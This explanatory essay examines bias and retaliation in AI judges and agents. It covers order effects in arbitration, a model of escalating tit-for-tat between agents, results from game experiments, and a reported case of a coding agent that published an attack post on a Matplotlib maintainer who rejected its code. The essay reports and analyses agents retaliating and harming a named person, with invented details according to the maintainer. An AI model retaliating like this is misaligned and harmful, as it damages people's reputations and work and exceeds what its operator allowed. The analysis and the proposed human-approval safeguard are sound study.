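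One dispute isn't enough to judge a system, so the employer repeats the test on 100 disputes. These invented results compare the two orders, with the names held constant.

| | Claimant wins when presented second | Respondent wins when claimant is presented second |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimant wins when presented first** | 44 | 14 |
| **Respondent wins when claimant is presented first** | 4 | 38 |

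The verdict changed with the order of the accounts in 18 disputes. Claimants won 14 of these only when their account came first, and the other 4 only when it came second. If repeating identical prompts changes 6 verdicts, the order probably accounts for about 12 of the 18. In total, claimants won 58 disputes when their account came first and 48 when it came second, so a system that always presented the claimant first would give claimants ten more wins per hundred disputes than one that always presented them second.

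An arbitration service could also run the system in both orders on live cases and give the human arbitrator both drafts whenever the drafts conflicted. The arbitrator would then know which cases were close enough for the order to matter.

Like any perspective swap, the test would miss a constant bias, which here would be a bias towards claimants. To detect that, the tester also needs cases that people have already decided and that the system did not see in training. The test also does not show whether the better-written submission has an unfair advantage. In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, when the most and least persuasive writers faced each other, the more persuasive one won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

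### When neutrality favours the wrongdoer

Treating both parties alike can fail a person who needs support. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models with the highest-scoring Reddit reply to each of 11,565 relationship posts. One poster said her partner monitored her location and restricted her friendships. The top reply began, "This is textbook abuse." The models tended to use therapeutic language whatever the topic, even where readers had given blunt practical advice. Like the models, the readers had heard only one side, so their verdicts could be wrong. But if the post was accurate, a reply that gently balanced the partner's needs against hers could have encouraged her to stay.

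The experiments on users in conflict do not address this objection, because they focused on people who were, or might have been, in the wrong. Becoming less willing to apologise is probably a bad result for those people, but it may be a good one for someone whose partner is abusing them.

A mediator can also favour a wrongdoer by proposing a compromise. If the seller did send the wrong jersey, the buyer should get a full refund. A partial refund lets the seller keep money for a mistake, even though it looks balanced because both sides give something up. The seller gains by making an unjustified demand and then settling for part of it.

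A perspective-invariant judge can side entirely with one party, as long as it reaches the same verdict whichever party tells the story. For example, it can side with a woman whose partner monitors her. If the partner describes the same conduct and asks whether he is wrong to want to know where she is, the model should tell him that his behavior is controlling. Invariance therefore protects victims as well, because a model that sides with whoever tells the story will reassure the abuser when he asks.

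An adviser who hears only one account can't check it. An abusive partner can describe himself as the victim, and a model that supports every apparent victim will support him too. One answer is for the model to consider how much harm its response would do if the account were false. Telling a frightened person how to reach a helpline or a safe place does little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, but declaring an absent partner an abuser could do much more. The model can therefore offer practical help at once and say that its judgment of the other person depends on the account being accurate.

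An arbitrator has less reason to give one party the benefit of the doubt, because each side can answer the other's claims. The parties may also disagree about whether any harm occurred and who caused it. If a model judges people more favorably when they have been harmed, as several did in the iPad story, it could rate a claimant as more credible just for alleging harm, before weighing the evidence.

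## Agents that retaliate

When the owner of the mug and the borrower each consult a chatbot, they still decide for themselves what to do next. An agent that can delete files, withhold payments or publish posts may instead retaliate without asking them. A magnitude gap could then do damage even if the agent were instructed to return only as much harm as it received. An agent that rates harm done to it 10% too high and harm it does 10% too low would return about 1.22 times what it received. If two such agents kept retaliating against each other, the tenth reply would do about 7.4 times the original harm.

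No published study seems to have measured these two errors in a language model. Experiments with games show how readily models forgive, but not how often they make these errors. There is also one well-documented case of an agent publicly attacking a person who had turned down its work.

### How equal replies grow

Suppose the two colleagues' agents share a drive, and the borrower's agent deletes ten minutes' worth of the other agent's work. The owner's agent has instructions to reply in kind, no more and no less. Let *h* be the true size of the harm, *v* the fraction by which an agent inflates harm it receives, and *p* the fraction by which it discounts harm it does. The owner's agent rates its loss at (1 + *v*)*h*, and it rates a reply of true size *r* at (1 − *p*)*r*. The two look equal to it when

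*r* = *kh*, where *k* = (1 + *v*)/(1 − *p*)

If *v* and *p* are both 0.1, the agent counts its ten lost minutes as 11. It counts only nine tenths of the damage it does, so it must delete 12.2 minutes of work for its reply to count as 11 too. The borrower's agent makes the same two errors and deletes 14.9 minutes in return. The tenth reply destroys 74 minutes of work, even though neither agent has ever, by its own count, done more harm than it suffered.

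In the notation used earlier for ratings from each side, *k* is *V*/*P*. The error can come from either side, so an agent that judged its own conduct accurately but overrated the harm it received by 22% would escalate just as fast.

Forgiveness can offset the gap. Let *f* be the fraction that an agent delivers of the reply it considers equal. Each reply is then *fk* times the last one, so the exchange dies down only if *fk* is below 1. The table shows what happens to the ten lost minutes when both agents have *v* = *p* = 0.1.

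| Share delivered (*f*) | Growth per reply (*fk*) | Loss from the tenth reply | Total loss if the exchange never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 74 minutes | No limit |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 26 minutes | No limit |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 8 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 4 seconds | 26 minutes |

Agents that forgive a little, holding back a tenth of each reply, still escalate. Agents that hold back a fifth eventually stop, but by then ten lost minutes have grown to a working day of lost time. One agent can also end the exchange alone, because escalation depends on the product of the two agents' growth rates. If the borrower's agent forgives nothing, the owner's agent has to keep *f* below 0.67 instead of 0.82.

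In the model, both agents always reply, their errors stay constant and nothing limits the damage. An agent allowed to delete only one file could not follow this curve for long.

### Pressing back with equal force

People escalate in this way when the harm is a push on the finger. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003), six pairs of participants took turns pressing on each other's left index finger. Each participant had instructions to match the force they had just felt, and did not know the other's instructions. A motor started the exchange with a force of 0.25 newtons. Over eight turns, the force rose by 3.2 newtons on average, or 38% per turn, and rose significantly in every pair.

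In a second experiment, 12 people tried to match a force from the motor. They pressed too hard when they pressed on their own finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. The brain apparently predicts the sensation that its own movement will cause and reduces it, so people perceive a force they produce themselves as about half as strong as an equal external force. This reduction is more than enough to explain the escalation, since growth of 38% per turn needs a *p* of only about 0.28 even if *v* is zero.

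The result confirms that two parties who both try to be fair can escalate, but it doesn't show how large *v* or *p* is in a language model, because a model has no such mechanism for predicting touch. Even in people, the magnitude gap concerns how they remember and judge a wrong, which may have little to do with how hard a push feels.

### Forgiveness in repeated games

Researchers usually study retaliation between models using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player more points in a single round, but players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating.

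In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, even when the order of the options, their labels or the currency was changed.

This may have been calculation rather than a grudge. In a game with a known number of rounds, constant defection is the self-interested choice, especially against an opponent who keeps cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, even before the other player had defected. GPT-4 could apparently still forgive, since it started cooperating again in the third round when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

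Newer models differ widely in how they respond to an opponent's moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. GPT-4.1's rates were 72.2% and 1.5%. The Gemini 3 models also cooperated after cooperation but almost never after a defection, while GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano mostly defected whatever the opponent did.

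The Claude models typically forgive 4% to 9% of defections. Affonso argues that such rates prevent a single defection from locking both players into defecting for good, but this is true only in a long game. A player that forgives 4.5% of defections takes about 22 rounds on average to forgive one, and these games lasted ten. However, a low rate isn't always a fault, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with an opponent who always defects.

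These games test something closer to *f*, the willingness to let a harm pass, and do not measure a magnitude gap. Each player knows from the rules exactly how many points a defection takes away, so there is no room to rate the loss higher than it was. Defections also come in only one size, so a model with a *k* of 1.22 could not defect 22% harder and could play exactly like a model with no gap.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a game that allows replies of different sizes. Two agents each choose a quantity, and a larger quantity from one lowers the other's profit. Their joint profit is highest when each chooses 3.75. In the sixth round, the researchers made the opponent jump to 5.625, and the language-model agent answered with 5.0. Measured from 3.75, the agent's increase was two thirds the size of the opponent's. When the opponent dropped to 2.5 in the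 next round, the agent went back to 3.75.

That exchange shrank, but the agent may have been retaliating very little. A player interested only in its own profit would have answered 5.625 with about 4.7, so self-interest accounts for three quarters of the increase. The players could again calculate every loss from the rules.

### Mistakes that look like attacks

Retaliation can also start without anyone intending harm. Researchers study this by adding noise, which randomly flips some of the players' moves. A player who sees a defection must then decide whether the other player meant it. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) cites a 1985 proof by Molander that tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks down at even a tiny error rate. One accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation that neither player has a reason to end.

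Mahadew and Shock built agents that estimate the other player's intentions. These agents were not language models. Suppose noise flips 10% of moves, and an agent is 95% sure that its opponent means to cooperate. After seeing a defection, it should put the chance that the defection was a mistake at 68%, so it forgives. If it was only 80% sure beforehand, that chance is 31%, so it retaliates.

In simulations of 5,000 rounds with 5% noise, two agents that reasoned like this cooperated more with each other than agents that judged only by actions. Between 10% and 15% noise, their mutual cooperation collapsed to about a quarter of rounds. Each agent treated the other's retaliation as evidence of hostility, which made it less likely to forgive the next mistake. Cooperation did not collapse when the same agents played against a tit-for-tat player, which holds no beliefs about its opponent and so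 cannot become more suspicious.

This is a second route to escalation, and it doesn't require misjudging the size of a harm. Similarly, in McCarthy and colleagues' imagined scenarios, people on the victim's side saw more intent but no more damage. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also markedly sensitive to noise in an earlier benchmark. It is therefore worth giving any agent with unreliable partners the hint that worked on GPT-4, that the other player can make mistakes.

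### Paying to punish

Some games let players pay to harm each other, which is closer to retaliation than refusing to cooperate is. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot that benefited everyone. Players could then spend a token to take three from another player.

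The option to punish typically raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the Qwen agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the six models tended to punish the most generous players, while the largest model punished those who gave least.

Teo found no sign of retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. But the published prompt for the punishment stage lists only each player's contribution in the current round, mentions no earlier punishment, and states that nobody will learn who punished them. An agent can't retaliate if it doesn't know that it was punished, or by whom. The result shows that these models punish badly, but not whether they would retaliate if they knew who had punished them.

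### What a direct test would need

The results of the experiments on judgment cannot be used as values for *v* and *p* because they are in the wrong units. For example, the blame rates that Li and colleagues reported for agents count how often a verdict about the cause of a failure changed with the model's role. They do not measure how much larger or smaller the harm seemed.

Severity ratings are closer to what the formula needs, but they would not be enough either. If a model rates the broken mug 7 out of 10 as the owner and 3 as the borrower, *V*/*P* is 2.33. But a 7 may not mean 2.33 times as much harm as a 3, and an agent may not retaliate in proportion to its rating.

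A better test would copy the finger experiment. Researchers could describe a set of lost files in words, without saying how long each took to make, and tell an agent that another agent had deleted one of its files. The agent would then choose which of the other agent's files to delete to make the losses equal. Since the researchers know how many hours each file took, they could calculate *k* as the ratio of the two losses. They could also ask the agent to match losses between two strangers, to measure how much of that ratio is ordinary misjudgment.

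### An attack on a software maintainer

On 11 February 2026, a coding agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent published the post after Shambaugh closed its request for a small change meant to make the library faster. The AI Incident Database lists the case under that date, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the same events a day later.

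Both sides published accounts of the dispute. MJ Rathbun (2026) wrote a second post on the same day, *Two Hours of War*, with headings such as "Gatekeeping Incident" and "Counterattack". Shambaugh (2026) replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three follow-ups.

| | The agent's account | Shambaugh's account |
|---|---|---|
| The rejection | Discrimination against an AI | Routine |
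| The reason for it | Ego and insecurity | A rule that a human must understand and answer for new code, and a task reserved for beginners |
| The code | A 36% speed-up, when he had merged a 25% one of his own | Too fragile and dependent on the machine, as the maintainers later decided |
| The attack post | Fighting back | An attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code |

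The two accounts agree on the central fact, that Shambaugh closed the request because an AI had made it. The agent's version otherwise has much in common with the victims' stories that Baumeister and his co-authors collected. The agent presents the rejection as arbitrary and as part of a wider injustice, and it plans to document future incidents. It also attributes Shambaugh's conduct to his character and its own conduct to what he did, as people tend to do when they explain negative events.

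Shambaugh was a victim too, and he also described the harm in strong terms, comparing it to blackmail and calling terror the appropriate response. But his account deserves more trust than the agent's. He gave reasons that fit the project's stated policy, and he had spent longer writing up the task for newcomers than he would have needed to make the change himself. The agent had no evidence for its claims about his feelings, and according to Shambaugh it presented invented details as fact.

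A closed request is a small setback, while an accusation against a named person can turn up whenever an employer searches for him. By outside standards, the reply was much larger than the provocation. The case still cannot give a value for *k*, because nothing suggests that the agent was trying to match the provocation. Its listed next steps included an appeal to the other maintainers, so the agent published the post at least partly to get the code accepted. An agent with no magnitude gap might have published the same post if it predicted that pressure would work.

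The dispute did not escalate as the formula describes either. The agent apologised within days and made no further attacks, although the original post stayed online. An agent's apology may be weak evidence of what it will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma to test whether four recent models cooperate after they apologise.

The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post instead of to his account or the full discussion. This is only his impression, and some commenters may have been bots, but it suggests that people also favour the side whose account they read.

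### How far a person directed it

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer and give it a personality in a text file. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They said they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. They had switched between models from several companies, so nobody can say which model wrote the post.

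The personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down or let anyone bully it, but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had been added. Gizmodo found sentences on the blog with blanks where a topic or an insight should have been, which suggests that the agent was following a template for personal-sounding posts. Much of its indignation may therefore have come from the role it had been given.

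Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is the activity record, which shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. Software was therefore probably doing the work, but an operator could have sent a single instruction at any point. The operator's statement cannot be verified, and, as The Decoder points out, it does not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

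If the statement is true, the most important decision came before the dispute. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. A rule that a person must approve anything an agent publishes about a named individual would have given the operator a chance to stop the post. The rule would work without anyone knowing *v* or *p*, because it blocks the reply however large a reply the agent thinks is fair. It would not restrain an operator who wanted the attack.
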